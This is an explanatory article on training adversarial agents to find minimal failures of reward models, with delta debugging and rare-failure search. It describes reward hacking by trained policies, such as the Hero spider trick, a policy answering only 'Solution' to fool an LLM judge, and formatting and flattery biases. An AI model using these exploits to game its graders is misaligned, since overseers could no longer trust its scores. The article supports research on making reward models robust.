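# Training agents to find minimal failures of a reward model, with human review of what they find

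## Reward models, reward hacking and the 2018 proposal

A reward model is a trained model, usually a neural network, that scores an output or a stretch of behaviour. Its developers intend the score to predict how people would judge that behaviour. They use it in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to repeat whatever earns reward. Some tasks come with a reward, such as the score in an Atari game, but writing a helpful answer or tidying a room does not, and a person cannot grade every attempt when training runs to thousands of hours of experience. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and use the model to grade the remaining attempts. The system trained on those grades is called a policy or, when it acts in a game or other environment, an agent.

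The reward model is only an approximation, and a policy trained hard against it tends to end up where the approximation is bad. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed training agents to find the reward model's errors, having a person review what they find, and adding those finds to the reward model's training data.

### Learning a score from comparisons

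People find it easier to compare two things consistently than to score each one consistently. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore showed contractors two video clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them, and they took three to five seconds to answer on average. Each answer yields a preference pair, meaning two clips, or two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one. These pairs make up the feedback dataset.

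To turn comparisons into scores, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests. It works much as Elo ratings do in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Write r(A) for the reward model's total score over clip A. The predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

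and the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is −ln P for whichever clip the person chose.

Suppose the model gives A a total of 2.0 and B a total of 1.0. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.73. If the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the person chose B, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and the next training step lowers A's score and raises B's. If the model had put A three points ahead and the person had chosen A, the loss would have been about 0.05 and the step would have changed the scores very little.

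The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1, so the scale has no natural zero. The labels also don't record how much better one clip is than the other. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, pointed out that a clip worth 10 points against one worth 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100. The model can learn the size of the difference only from other pairs that link the two clips. They also allowed for labelling mistakes by assuming that one answer in ten is random, which replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05 and caps the loss from any single pair at about 3.

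With the reward model in hand, training the policy is ordinary reinforcement learning. In a game, the agent plays, the reward model scores what appears on the screen, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent towards higher totals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual arrangement for language models: the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also keep a copy of a reference model, typically the policy as it stood before this training, and charge the policy for drifting away from it. For a response y to a prompt x, the policy then earns

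r(x, y) − β · ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to that response. If the policy has become twenty times as likely as the reference model to write a certain reply, and β is 0.1, the charge is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3 points. Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It serves as a rough gauge of how hard a policy has optimised.

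### Reward hacking and the Atari experiment

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend and would reject. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagined a cleaning robot that earns reward whenever it sees no mess, and so might close its eyes. DeepMind (2020) compared such behaviour to a student copying a classmate's homework to get the marks without learning anything. Surprising behaviour is not always a hack, and telling the difference requires someone who knows the purpose of the task. Leike and colleagues contrasted hacks with move 37 of AlphaGo, the Go program, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in its favour.

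Ibarz and colleagues gave the clearest early demonstration of reward hacking with a learned reward. They used nine Atari games because researchers can hide a game's true score from the agent and check it afterwards. In their normal procedure, the agent and the reward model trained together. The agent first imitated expert play, then trained for 50 million steps. The reward model learned from 6,800 labelled pairs of 25-step clips, 500 of them provided at the start and the rest during training. In most runs, a program that read the true game reward labelled the pairs instead of a person.

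They then took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent from scratch against it. The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games, even though it had a finished reward model from its first step. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the training curves show predicted reward rising while the game score fell sharply. Those curves trace one run per game, so I would not rely on their exact shape, but the final scores are consistent with them.

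Leike described the loophole in Hero in a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). The game gives points for shooting spiders. The agent learned to stand close to a spider, start to fire and turn away, so that the shot missed. The reward model gave reward as if the shot were about to hit, but the spider survived, so the agent could repeat the trick indefinitely. This fits the finding by Ibarz and colleagues that learned and true reward matched less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000, which leaves room to exploit badly timed rewards. In ordinary play, a shot fired beside a spider nearly always hits, so a model that gives the reward slightly early looks accurate until an agent learns to shoot without hitting.

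Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar a year earlier in Pong. When they gathered labels only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score them, and played the same volley over and over.

Over-optimisation is the gradual form of the same problem, in which the policy improves at first and then gets worse with further training against the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by optimising policies against a proxy reward model and using a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. The gap between proxy and gold scores grew predictably with optimisation. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty raised the proxy score attainable at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score.

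More data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a law that relates performance to both the amount of preference data and the KL budget. They tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and it explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. But the location of the errors matters too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, stresses that a reward model can predict its existing labels well and still be unreliable in the regions that optimisation will move towards. The frozen Atari models, for instance, had come from successful runs.

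### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Researchers had already met a related weakness in image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network gets it wrong. Adversarial training uses such inputs as lessons. For each training image x with label y, the algorithm looks for the small alteration δ that raises the loss most, and then trains the network on x + δ with the old label:

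minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and ε for the largest alteration allowed. Leike and colleagues called this the most effective defence so far, based on experiments. It relies on ε being small enough that the altered photograph still shows the same object, so the original label still holds and nobody has to check the picture again. But an altered essay or a new way of playing a game may be better or worse than the original, so somebody has to judge it afresh.

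An agent also differs from an attacker who can edit pixels at will. Leike and colleagues noted that, to fool a reward model that scores gameplay, the agent must find actions that produce the misleading sequence of observations.

### What the 2018 paper proposed

The proposal itself, section 5.8 of the paper, is a few sentences long. It contains no algorithm and no experiment, and it stands among ten approaches that Leike and colleagues offered as directions to explore. They began from the difficulty that nobody knew how to define an adversarial perturbation rigorously and in general. To cover more cases than small changes to pixels, they suggested training agents to discover three things:

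- weaknesses in the reward model;
- opportunities for reward hacking;
- the minimal perturbation that leads to an unacceptable outcome.

The 2018 proposal does not further define weaknesses or opportunities for reward hacking, and the two overlap. A weakness can be any wrong score, including a low score for good behaviour. An opportunity for reward hacking is narrower, since an agent must be able to reach the behaviour and gain from it. The spider trick in Hero is an example of both.

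The search for a minimal perturbation has a different kind of target, the smallest change that leads to an unacceptable outcome. By an unacceptable outcome, Leike and colleagues meant one so bad that the agent must avoid it altogether, such as a personal assistant writing an email it should never write or a cooking robot using poisonous ingredients. The reward model need not be at fault, because an agent can also fail when its own policy is brittle, and the work they cited here concerns catastrophic failures of trained agents. Their wording doesn't make clear whether the change applies to what the reward model scores or to the situation the agent faces.

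Leike and colleagues compared the searching agents to red teams, groups whose job is to find the attacks an adversary might use. The user then reviews the failures the agents find and adds them to the feedback dataset. The researchers warned that even if the method works, "it might push the data requirements beyond affordable limits".

The paper lists five challenges for reward modelling: the amount of feedback, the distribution of feedback, reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes, and the reward-result gap. The reward-result gap is the difference between the reward model and the reward that the agent appears to pursue, and it can exist even when the reward model is correct. Leike and colleagues listed adversarial training as an approach to the last three challenges but not to the amount of feedback, which is consistent with their warning.

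### Searching ahead of the policy

The obvious alternative is online feedback, in which people keep labelling the policy's behaviour while it trains. This has worked well in Atari games. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback, and they compared correcting loopholes during training to adversarial training. For example, an annotator who sees the agent turning away from the spider prefers a clip in which the spider dies, and that preference changes the reward model.

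The annotator can do this only once the policy shows the behaviour often enough to appear in the sample. Ibarz and colleagues drew clips at random. They collected 6,300 later labels over 500 iterations, and each label compared two clips, so the annotator saw an average of about 25 clips per iteration of 100,000 steps. At that rate, an exploit that fills one clip in a thousand would reach the annotator about once every 40 iterations, or four million steps of play. The delay does little harm in a game, because the researchers can restart it. Leike and colleagues objected that such feedback is "only reactive", which is inadequate where even one occurrence is unacceptable. A user could try to imagine bad cases in advance and label those. The adversarial proposal gives much of that work to an agent that is rewarded in training for finding failures.

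*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes an analysis in which retraining reward models on updated human feedback slowed over-optimisation, but the gains diminished over successive iterations. That result concerns updated feedback in general, so it does not show how quickly the gains from deliberately searching for failures would shrink.

Amodei and colleagues had described a deliberate search before 2018, under the heading of adversarial reward functions. They observed that a static reward function cannot respond to the potentially powerful agent learning from it, and suggested making the reward function an agent too, one that looks for scenarios the learning system rates highly and a human rates low. They said this checking agent must be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent it checks. The 2018 proposal added the search for a minimal perturbation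 and specified how a discovered case goes through the user's review and into the feedback dataset. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, later trained a language model to do this kind of searching.

Put in order, and with the steps that the 2018 text leaves implicit, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Decide what counts as a failure, and what makes one minimal.
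2. Train an agent or model, the adversary, to find failures of the current reward model.
3. Have people review the finds and discard those that are not failures.
4. Add the confirmed cases, with their correct labels, to the feedback dataset.
5. Retrain the reward model on the enlarged dataset.
6. Search again, to learn whether the repair holds against an adversary that adapts to it.
7. Count the labels and computation spent, and decide whether another round is affordable.

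## What counts as a failure, and as a minimal one

An adversary searching for failures needs a rule for recognising one. The rule has to compare the reward model's score with a second judgment of how good the response is. The source of that second judgment, called the reference judge, can be a person, a stronger model, or a hidden true reward such as the game score in the Atari experiments.

### Relative and absolute failures

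Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, and suppose the reference judge prefers response a to response b. The pair is a failure if

r(x, b) > r(x, a)

A reversed pair alone does not show whether the bad response scores too high or the good one too low. The difference matters because training pulls a policy towards overrated responses and away from underrated ones. The scores of other responses to the same prompt can show which it is. If ordinary good answers score between 1 and 3 and ordinary bad ones between −2 and 0, then a bad answer at 4 is overrated and a good answer at −1 is underrated.

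The absolute version needs no partner. Response y is a failure if the reference judge calls it unacceptable and

r(x, y) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the developers choose. This catches cases that a comparison misses. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, reproduced two answers to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. One worked through several steps to v = 24 and scored 4.8. The other gave v = 4, with a stated confidence of 95 per cent, and scored 2.4. The solution is v = −1, so both answers are wrong and the pair contains no clear reversal, but a threshold of 2 would flag them both.

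The threshold τ is hard to set because the scale has no natural zero, and a score of 2 may be high for one prompt and low for another. A workable choice is to set τ separately for each prompt, for example at the median score of answers that the reference judge has approved. A model that grades answers yes or no already has a threshold built in.

Neither definition covers what Leike and colleagues called reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the feedback, the reward model's code or the memory that holds the reward. The reward model may still score every input correctly, so the remedy is better security rather than more labels.

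### Reference judges and chance reversals

Researchers cannot distinguish a hack from an unexpectedly good answer by the score alone, so they like tasks where answers are easy to check another way. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as judges on questions in mathematics, coding, logic and general knowledge, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. A second model rewrote the incorrect answer to display a suspected bias, such as novelty, and the researchers counted a failure whenever the judge chose it. The average error rate across seven judges rose by 6.9 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 41.7 to 52.5 per cent. The correctness labels remain valid only if the rewritten answer is still wrong, and Lai and colleagues checked that the rise in errors was not explained by rewrites that changed the answer.

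Their rule for accepting a bias was looser, because any rise in a judge's error rate counted, even for a judge that started at 48.6 per cent, barely better than chance. Similarly, a reversal in a single comparison is weak evidence of a failure when the two responses are nearly equal. Suppose each score carries a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The scores then come out in the wrong order about 44 per cent of the time when the true gap between two responses is 0.1, but only about 0.2 per cent of the time when the gap is 2. An adversary rewarded for any reversal will mostly find near-ties, and reviewers will spend their time arguing over them.

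A stricter criterion requires a margin on both sides. The reward model must score the worse response at least m points higher, and the reference judge must clearly prefer the other response, for instance by four reviewers out of five. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 2.2 points corresponds to a predicted preference of 90 per cent. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) set a similar standard for image classifiers by announcing a contest for models that make no confident mistakes, with contestants checking that the attacking images were unambiguous.

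A margin also makes small, consistent biases easy to miss. If complimenting the user raises any response's score by 0.3 points, every pair's score difference may fall below the margin, yet a policy can gain those points on every response. Finding this bias requires averaging the score difference over many pairs that differ only in the compliment.

### Inputs that an agent can produce

A reward model's failure creates an opportunity for reward hacking only if the policy can trigger it. A language model can in principle write any response, but the user writes the prompt. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the inputs of an existing reward-model benchmark. One alteration pasted the better answer into the prompt with an instruction to ignore it. A reward model that fails on this input has a weakness, but the policy can't add that text to the prompt.

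*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started from a failure that a policy had already reached. During one training run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). It had begun to answer with only phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", because the language model grading it kept marking them correct.

An agent in a game or a building gives the reward model a trajectory, which is a sequence of actions and observations. A trajectory is reachable if some series of actions from a permitted starting point can produce it. An adversary that edits video frames directly will find failures on unreachable trajectories. Those may still be worth fixing, but a search for reward hacks should let the adversary act in the agent's environment, or replay the edited actions to see what they lead to.

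### Two meanings of minimal

A minimal failure can be the failing input closest to an acceptable one. Starting from an acceptable response y₀, the search looks for

the y that minimises d(y₀, y), subject to y being a failure

where d is some measure of distance. Alternatively, a minimal failure can be a failing input from which nothing more can go. The two can look very different. A careful 400-word answer about a medicine, with "5 mg" changed to "50 mg", may be as close as possible to an acceptable answer, though most of its words have nothing to do with the error. The reply "Solution" leaves almost nothing to remove but is nowhere near a good answer.

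Small edits can expose two opposite faults in a reward model. The score may change when the quality of the answer does not, as with classical adversarial examples, or it may hardly change when the quality collapses, as would happen if the reward model overlooked the wrong dose. The 2018 phrase about a minimal perturbation that leads to an unacceptable outcome fits the wrong dose better. Wu and colleagues studied edits that should leave the ranking of two answers unchanged, and described work on edits that alter the meaning as complementary.

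### Measuring distance

For images, researchers usually measure distance with a norm of the difference in pixel values: the number of pixels changed, the square root of the summed squared changes, or the largest single change. For text, they can count the words inserted, deleted and replaced, or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to passages so that similar passages get similar lists. For several of their alterations, Wu and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the embeddings of the old and new text, where 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. If the similarity was lower, they tried again, up to ten times.

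The measures fail in both directions, as these mostly invented cases show.

| Measure | Small distance, large difference | Large distance, small difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | A few dark pixels turn a 3 into an 8 | The whole photograph shifts by one pixel |
| Words changed | "Take 5 mg" becomes "take 50 mg" | A faithful paraphrase |
| Embedding similarity | A sentence and its negation | Typing errors that a reader barely notices |
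| Actions changed | One early turn sends a robot down the stairs | Another route to the same room |
| States visited | A gripper stops a millimetre from a glass, or knocks it over | The same job in a mirror-image room |

The example of shifting an image by one pixel comes from *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). Most people would hardly notice the shift, but for most images it is a large change under any pixel norm. Distance is even harder to define for trajectories, because one changed action can alter every later observation. Leike and colleagues proposed no distance measure for them.

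A judge can also rate how small an edit is. He et al. had two language models rate rewritten responses from 1 to 10, and the rewrites from their method averaged above 9 with both. But the rating also covered whether the edit had added or removed the intended feature, so it is closer to a quality check than to a measure of distance between the original and the rewrite.

### The objection that no general definition exists

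Leike and colleagues cited two papers from the same year on the lack of a general definition. In one, Gilmer and colleagues found no consistent definition of an adversarial example in the literature. More than fifty papers on defences used the same game, in which an attacker receives a random image and may change it by at most ε. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would have to make unnoticeable changes, but found no compelling example. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture because the viewers don't mind, and a spammer writes the message from scratch.

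They therefore sorted attackers by how freely they can choose an input. Some must make undetectable changes, some must preserve the content of a given input, some need only avoid suspicion, some must deliver a payload such as an advertisement, and some can submit anything. They define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whatever the size of the change. The contest in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* also dropped every limit on distance.

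This objection applies fully to reward models. A policy's outputs need not stay close to a good answer, so a reward model that is robust to every small edit may still give a high score to nonsense that the policy wrote from scratch.

But the definition of failure given above doesn't use a distance measure. It needs only a score and a reference judge. Minimality matters afterwards, because a minimal failure is easier to review and its cause is easier to see. For that purpose, the distance measure need only be explicit and suited to the material. With a poor measure, the reviewer may read a longer case than necessary, but the case is still a failure.

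The reply does not justify a claim such as "this reward model has no failures within five word changes". That claim depends on whether five word changes mean anything to people, and on how good the search is. The closest failure a search finds gives only an upper limit on the distance to the closest one that exists. Gilmer and colleagues noted that computing robustness exactly under pixel norms is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for every network. Later attacks showed that 18 proposed defences were weaker than first reported.

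### Delta debugging

Shrinking a failure by removing parts doesn't require choosing a distance measure, and software engineers have long automated it. In *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) wanted to help the developers of the Mozilla web browser, who in July 1999 had more than 370 open bug reports that nobody had simplified. Their method, delta debugging, divides an input that crashes a program into parts and discards those that aren't needed to cause the crash.

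The ideal result would be the smallest failing subset of the original parts. Finding it by testing alone means trying every subset, 2ⁿ of them for n parts, which is 256 for eight parts and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Zeller and Hildebrandt settled for a 1-minimal result, one in which removing any single part makes the failure disappear. Removing two parts together might still leave a smaller failure. The algorithm runs as follows:

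1. Split the failing input into two chunks of similar size.
2. Test each chunk alone. If one fails, keep only that chunk and go back to step 1.
3. Otherwise, test the input with each chunk removed in turn. If what remains still fails, discard the removed chunk and repeat from step 2 with the chunks that are left.
4. If no test fails, double the number of chunks, up to one part per chunk, and repeat from step 2.
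5. Stop when every chunk is a single part and removing any of them ends the failure.

In the best case, one part causes the failure and every subset containing it also fails. The method is then a binary search and takes at most 2 log₂ n tests for n parts. In the worst case it takes n² + 3n tests. For eight parts these limits are 6 and 88 tests, and for a hundred they are about 13 and 10,300.

The Mozilla example resembles the problem of shortening an agent's trajectory. A user had reported a crash after a series of steps, and the recording contained 95 mouse and keyboard actions. The program replayed shortened recordings and, in 82 tests, cut the actions to three: open the print dialog, press the mouse button on "Print", and release it. This did not require defining a distance between recordings.

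The last few cuts can take many tests. One program crashed on an input of a million random characters. It took 494 tests to reduce that input to 2,122 characters, and over 10,000 more to remove one more character. When a person has to take part in the tests, it makes sense to stop once the case is short enough to read.

### An invented example with eight sentences

The following response and its scores are illustrative. A user asks, "Can I eat cooked rice that stood on the counter all night?" The reward model scores the answer 3.8, and a score of 2.0 or more counts as high. For simplicity, each sentence adds a fixed amount to the score, shown in brackets, whereas a real reward model's score depends on how the sentences combine.

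1. Good question. (0.3)
2. Many people cook too much. (0.1)
3. Yes, it is safe to eat. (0.9)
4. Next time, put leftovers in the fridge within an hour. (0.6)
5. Rice comes in many varieties. (0.1)
6. Food safety experts agree. (1.4)
7. A rice cooker can help. (0.1)
8. I hope this helps! (0.3)

Sentence 3 is the harmful one, because bacteria in rice left out overnight can produce a toxin that survives reheating. A shortened answer still counts as a failure if it scores at least 2.0 and tells the user that the rice is safe.

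| Test | Sentences kept | Score | Still harmful? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1–4; 5–8 | 1.9; 1.9 | Not asked | Split into quarters |
| 3–6 | 1–2; 3–4; 5–6; 7–8 | 0.4; 1.5; 1.5; 0.4 | Not asked | Remove one quarter at a time |
| 7 | 3–8 | 3.4 | Yes | Discard 1 and 2 |
| 8 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | 1.9 | Not asked | Put 5 and 6 back |
| 9 | 3–6 | 3.0 | Yes | Discard 7 and 8 |
| 10–13 | 3; 4; 5; 6 | 0.9; 0.6; 0.1; 1.4 | Not asked | Remove one sentence at a time |
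| 14 | 4, 5, 6 | 2.1 | No | Put 3 back |
| 15 | 3, 5, 6 | 2.4 | Yes | Discard 4 |
| 16 | 3, 6 | 2.3 | Yes | Discard 5 and stop |

The result is "Yes, it is safe to eat. Food safety experts agree." Without the first sentence the answer is harmless, and without the second it scores only 0.9. The table leaves out repeats of earlier tests, since a program can store those results.

### Two checks for every cut

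A program can tell whether a browser has crashed, but a shortened response needs two checks. Checking whether the score is still high takes a fraction of a second, while checking whether the response is still bad may require a person. The score alone is not enough. In test 14, the three remaining sentences score 2.1, but they give sound advice about leftovers and no longer say that the rice is safe.

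Checking the score first already reduces the reviewer's work, since only five of the 16 shortened answers scored high enough to need a human verdict. Developers can reduce it further by asking the reviewer at the start to mark the words that make the response bad. The program then never removes those words, checks only the score after each cut, and returns to the reviewer with the final version. In the rice example, the reviewer would answer two questions instead of five. He and colleagues used a related method, in which a language model first picks out the phrases that show a given behaviour and a rewriting model then edits around them.

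Marking works less well when the fault is an omission, or when another sentence corrects it. If an answer states a myth and then refutes it, deleting the refutation creates a new failure. Zeller and Hildebrandt had the same problem with crashing programs, because a shortened input could cause a different crash. When they repeated their tests and also required the program to crash at the same place, the minimised inputs were longer for three of the six programs. The equivalent here is to record why the reviewer rejected the original response, and to accept a cut only if that reason still holds.

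A stronger language model can also review the intermediate cuts, with a person confirming the last one. But cutting produces fragments, and some model judges do worst on those.

### How present reward models respond

After their training run collapsed, Zhao and colleagues tested a range of model judges on ten nearly empty responses. Each judge saw a question, the correct answer and a response, and had to say whether the response matched the answer. The questions came from five datasets, three of them mathematical. The responses included a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:" and the word "Solution" in several languages. None of them answers the question, so every "yes" is a false positive and nobody has to label the cases.

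| Judge | Average false positives | Highest rate for one response on one dataset | Agreement with people on ordinary responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |

Agreement here is Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), which Zhao and colleagues measured on 500 responses they had judged themselves. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with them closely but still accepted about two in three empty responses, so good performance on ordinary answers gave little indication of this failure. Claude 4 Sonnet's acceptance rate averaged 12.4 per cent, but it accepted a blank space for 57.7 per cent of the questions in one mathematics set. All these judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have different rates.

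Within the Qwen2.5 family, the false-positive rate did not fall steadily with model size. It was lowest for the smallest model, which hardly agreed with people. It rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Removing the question from the judge's input had a much larger effect. For Qwen2.5-72B, average false positives on school arithmetic fell from 87.6 per cent to zero. They fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent on a set of general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to assess an answer.

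Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models on full-length answers altered in 28 ways, including paraphrases, typing errors, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in computer code. They compared rankings rather than raw scores because putting ten quotation marks around an answer, for example, doesn't change its meaning but might justify a lower mark for style. Adding the marks to both answers should not change which is better.

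Accuracy fell for every type of model, sometimes below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In the benchmark's mathematics problems, correct solutions always gave the result in a box, while incorrect ones always gave it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one model's accuracy from above 95 per cent to 73 per cent, which suggests that it had partly learned the formatting. These alterations did not target any particular model, and Wu and colleagues expected learned attacks, such as automated word substitution, to lower accuracy further. They also acknowledged that their automatic paraphrases might not preserve meaning exactly, so some of the reversals may be legitimate.

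He and colleagues looked for the specific phrases responsible for a score. Given two responses, a trained language model proposes a behaviour that might explain why one scored higher. A rewriting model adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible, and the reward model scores both again. In one example, the question was what FM systems are used for, according to a given statement. Deleting the words "According to the statement" from a correct answer lowered its score from 2.3 to 0.9. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that difference predicts that about 80 per cent of people would prefer the version with the phrase, though the two answers say the same thing.

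Not every such edit reveals an error. When the rewriting model added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a muddled answer about flying cattle, the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0, but the answer had also improved. A change in score is evidence of failure only when the reference judge finds no matching change in quality. The proposed explanations are also unreliable. In the best setting, adding and removing the behaviour both moved the score as predicted in 48 per cent of cases, so even a plausible explanation for a high score still needs to be tested against the reward model.

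### What a reviewer gains and what a short case can hide

A minimal case takes less time to read and narrows the possible causes. It also combines duplicates, since, as Zeller and Hildebrandt pointed out, one simplified report can replace several that differ only in irrelevant detail. If the reviewer labels two responses that differ in a single phrase, the label can only concern that phrase, whereas a label on two unrelated essays doesn't indicate to the reward model which of their many differences mattered.

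But a short case can make a failure look stranger and rarer than it is. Few users would accept the bare word "Solution" as an answer, and a reviewer might dismiss it without a record of the training run that produced it. A short case can also hide the role of context. Zhao and colleagues had to remove the question to find that it mattered. If they had shortened only the response, they would have identified the word "Solution" and missed the question's importance.

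Delta debugging also returns only one cause, even if there are several. The web page that crashed Mozilla contained more than one copy of the faulty element, and the algorithm kept one. Zeller and Hildebrandt recommended fixing that fault and then testing the original input again. The rice answer shows why the original is worth keeping. Its sentences 1, 3, 4 and 8 also form a minimal failure, with a score of 2.1. They combine a false assurance with pleasantries and one piece of good advice, and don't mention experts. Delta debugging didn't try that combination in its 16 tests. If retraining removed the whole 1.4-point bonus for the sentence about experts, the original answer would still score 2.4.

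## Searching when failures are rare

Delta debugging needs an input that already causes a failure. If a system fails once in a hundred thousand attempts, finding that first input is most of the work, and random search is very slow.

### How many trials random testing takes

Suppose a system fails with probability ε on each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nε)

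To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below ε, a tester needs about 3/ε independent trials with no failures. A system that fails at rate ε would pass n such trials in a row with probability of about e^(−nε), which falls to 5 per cent when n = ln 20 / ε.

If a policy hacks its reward in one episode out of 10,000, a tester who watches 1,000 episodes has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no hacks. The chance is still 37 per cent after 10,000 episodes and falls to 5 per cent only after 30,000. At one minute per episode, watching 30,000 episodes would take 500 hours. Measuring the rate takes even longer, because the relative error of a simple count is about 1/√k after k failures. An estimate with a 10 per cent relative error therefore needs about 100 failures, or about a million episodes.

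Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, gave the example of a carmaker for whom one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is worth deploying only if its accident rate is below 10⁻⁸ per mile, and random testing needs at least 100 million miles to show that. By the formula above, 95 per cent confidence requires 300 million miles without an accident. The car's average score would not reveal the problem, because failures this rare hardly change an average unless each carries an enormous penalty.

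### Learning where an agent fails

Leike and colleagues cited this paper in the 2018 proposal, while it was under anonymous review. It tests a trained agent's policy rather than a learned reward model, and no human reviews the results. An adversary picks the situation in which the agent starts, the agent acts, and a simulator reports whether it crashed or fell. The adversary looks for likely failures, whether or not they are minimal. The paper is useful for the proposal because it shows how to search for failures when random trials almost never produce one.

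The method depends on a failure predictor, f(x), a neural network that estimates how likely the agent is to fail from starting condition x. With a perfect predictor, the fastest search would test the single worst condition over and over. A learned predictor may be wrong about which condition is worst, so Uesato and colleagues used a looser rule:

1. Draw a large batch of starting conditions from those the agent would ordinarily meet (1,000 in one experiment, 10,000 in the other).
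2. Compute f(x) for all of them, which costs almost nothing.
3. Run the agent from the condition with the highest f(x).
4. If the agent does not fail, draw a new batch and repeat.

A predictor needs failures to learn from, but one of their agents, a simulated humanoid, fell only about once in 110,000 episodes after training for roughly 300,000. Running the finished agent for another 300,000 episodes would have produced about three examples. They instead used failures already recorded during training, when earlier versions of the same agent fell far more often. The predictor therefore has a second input, θ, which describes how far the agent's training had progressed and how much random noise the training procedure was adding to its actions.

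A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose the failure probability is a product, f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ), where g measures how hard situation x is and h measures how fragile agent θ is. An early agent that fails 1,000 times as often provides 1,000 times as many failures for learning g. We still know little about the value of h for the finished agent, but h multiplies every prediction by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking of situations, which is all the search uses.

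The experiments used two simulated tasks. In the first, the agent drives a car, the starting condition is the shape of the track, and any collision with a wall is a failure. In the second, the agent controls a humanoid, the starting condition is its standing pose, and a fall is a failure. The table gives the median and range, over five agents, of the expected number of episodes to find one failure.

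| Task | Random testing | Replaying training failures | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | Found none | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 33 (19–56) |

Search time for the humanoid fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. With ten times as many candidates per batch, the median number of episodes per search fell further, to 3 for driving and 11 for the humanoid.

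The middle column matters to anyone who plans to repair a system and test it again. It gives the results for a simple adversary that reruns the starting conditions on which the agent failed during training. These conditions caused no failures in the finished driving agents or in one humanoid agent, although both kinds of agent could still fail. An agent can learn to handle the specific cases it has met while keeping the underlying weakness, and so could a reward model retrained on its known failures.

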